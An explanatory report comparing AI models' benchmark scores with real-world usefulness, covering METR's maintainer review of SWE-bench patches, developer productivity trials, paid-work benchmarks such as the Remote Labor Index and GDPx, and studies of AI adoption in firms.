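METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all accepted years earlier.

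The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

The tests passed about 56% of the models' patches. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points lower before the adjustment and an average of 24 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes, but changing it by one standard error would change the adjusted gap by only about three points.

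The gap between two models' test scores was also a poor guide to the gap in how much of their code maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, just two fewer than Sonnet 4.5, but its code was substantially worse by the maintainers' standards.

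METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a check of 27 tasks, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 18%, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that overly strict tests are common. The real gap is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 24 points.

The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompts or feedback would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the gap may be quite different for today's models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had set records on release.

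### Do stronger models make programmers faster?

The best models of early 2025 could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But that year, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 real tasks and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them faster. Domenic, a participant who worked on the browser project jsdom, gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40% for the slowdown.

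That result is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR's follow-up study, which began in August 2025, gave no reliable figure. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

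METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot that avoids the first problem, because every participant gets a model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

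This is some of the most direct evidence that a higher-scoring model is more useful. Fable 5 is about seven points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, and the gain appeared in people's work rather than in another automatic test. But the study is a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. It also compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

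### Comparing models on paid work

Several newer benchmarks use assignments that someone would pay for. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the model's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score at launch was 2.5%, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the launch to October 2025 and gives a score of 16.1% for July 2026. Better harnesses account for part of the rise. The table compares three models' results with their scores on two coding benchmarks.

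| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 80% | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 69% | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 59% | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The models rank in the same order on all three, even though most freelance projects in the index are not ordinary programming. Three models would match a given order by chance one time in six, so this is modest evidence on its own. The result fits Ho and colleagues' earlier finding that a single ability score predicts most of the variation across benchmarks. But the gaps between models differ in size. Fable 5 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the freelance projects, but only about a sixth higher on SWE-bench Pro.

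The order is much less stable for models that are closer together. The next table compares the leading Claude Fable and GPT Astra models of the time on four tests of professional work.

| Test | Claude Fable | GPT Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work, October | 65% (5.1) | 65% (6) |
| Epoch AI's own work, November | 82% (5.2) | 65% (6.2) |
| GDPx, November | 16.4% (5.2) | 19.3% (6.2) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 9.6% (5.1) | 4.8% (6) |

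GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that "OpenAI is the current king". But Astra's lead is about six tasks, less than one standard error by the simple formula. Safety filters also lower both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Someone who needs help in those fields should count the refusals as failures, but they are weak evidence of what the model could do without the filters.

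Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, and a model passes an assignment only if it meets 95% of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 10.8%, although Anthropic ranks the Sonnet line below Opus and Fable. Fable 5.1 led Astra by the equivalent of two or three assignments. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so an independent test would be more convincing.

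An earlier case comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models on these tasks with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of direct comparisons equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led with 1,667, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,633 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,606. By this formula, Sonnet would beat the more expensive Opus in 54% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 would beat Opus in 59%. A model can therefore rank clearly below another on the leaderboard and still do better work in about two out of five comparisons.

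OpenAI published no GDPval scores for GPT-6 Astra, EconoTimes reported in October 2026, so the benchmark can't settle how the newest models compare. Kan and colleagues object that GDPval covers fields selected for their share of the economy, rather than those where AI would be most valuable. Their approach suits people who want to follow the best models, but selecting fields by economic share is better for estimating how many jobs AI might affect.

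Anyone choosing between models with similar scores is better off testing them on the work they will be used for. Even splitting a general index by subject can help. GPT-6 Astra's first results put it two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. People may also care about qualities that these scores don't measure. Kan and colleagues report that many users praised Gemini 4 Neon over GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon scored only 10.1% on GDPx. They also find OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with".

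### From tasks to jobs

Benchmark scores are a better guide to whether models are improving at real work than to how well they do it. In a 2025 study, METR found little sign that models were improving more slowly on somewhat more realistic tasks, though it couldn't rule out slower improvement across the full range of work in a software job. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index also shows that models are getting better at paid work as their benchmark scores rise. But the best score on that index in July was only about 16%, while the leading models were close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

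Even a model that does one part of a job well may change the whole job only a little. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes in work at firms that had adopted them with those at firms that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output or employment.

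With agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. We would expect this if many patches pass their tests but fall short of what maintainers want. Coding benchmarks measure the writing of code, which became faster, but not the work of reviewing it.

Epoch AI's polling likewise finds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI researcher tested models on three of his own tasks, including moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The model handled some of the article but did badly on the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that a model could do the whole task by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028.

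Fable 5.1 already meets the employee standard at making basic charts, one of Epoch AI's tasks. It usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their October test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. They learned this by giving the model the task, because its index score could not have shown that it would handle basic charts but get a more complex graphic wrong.
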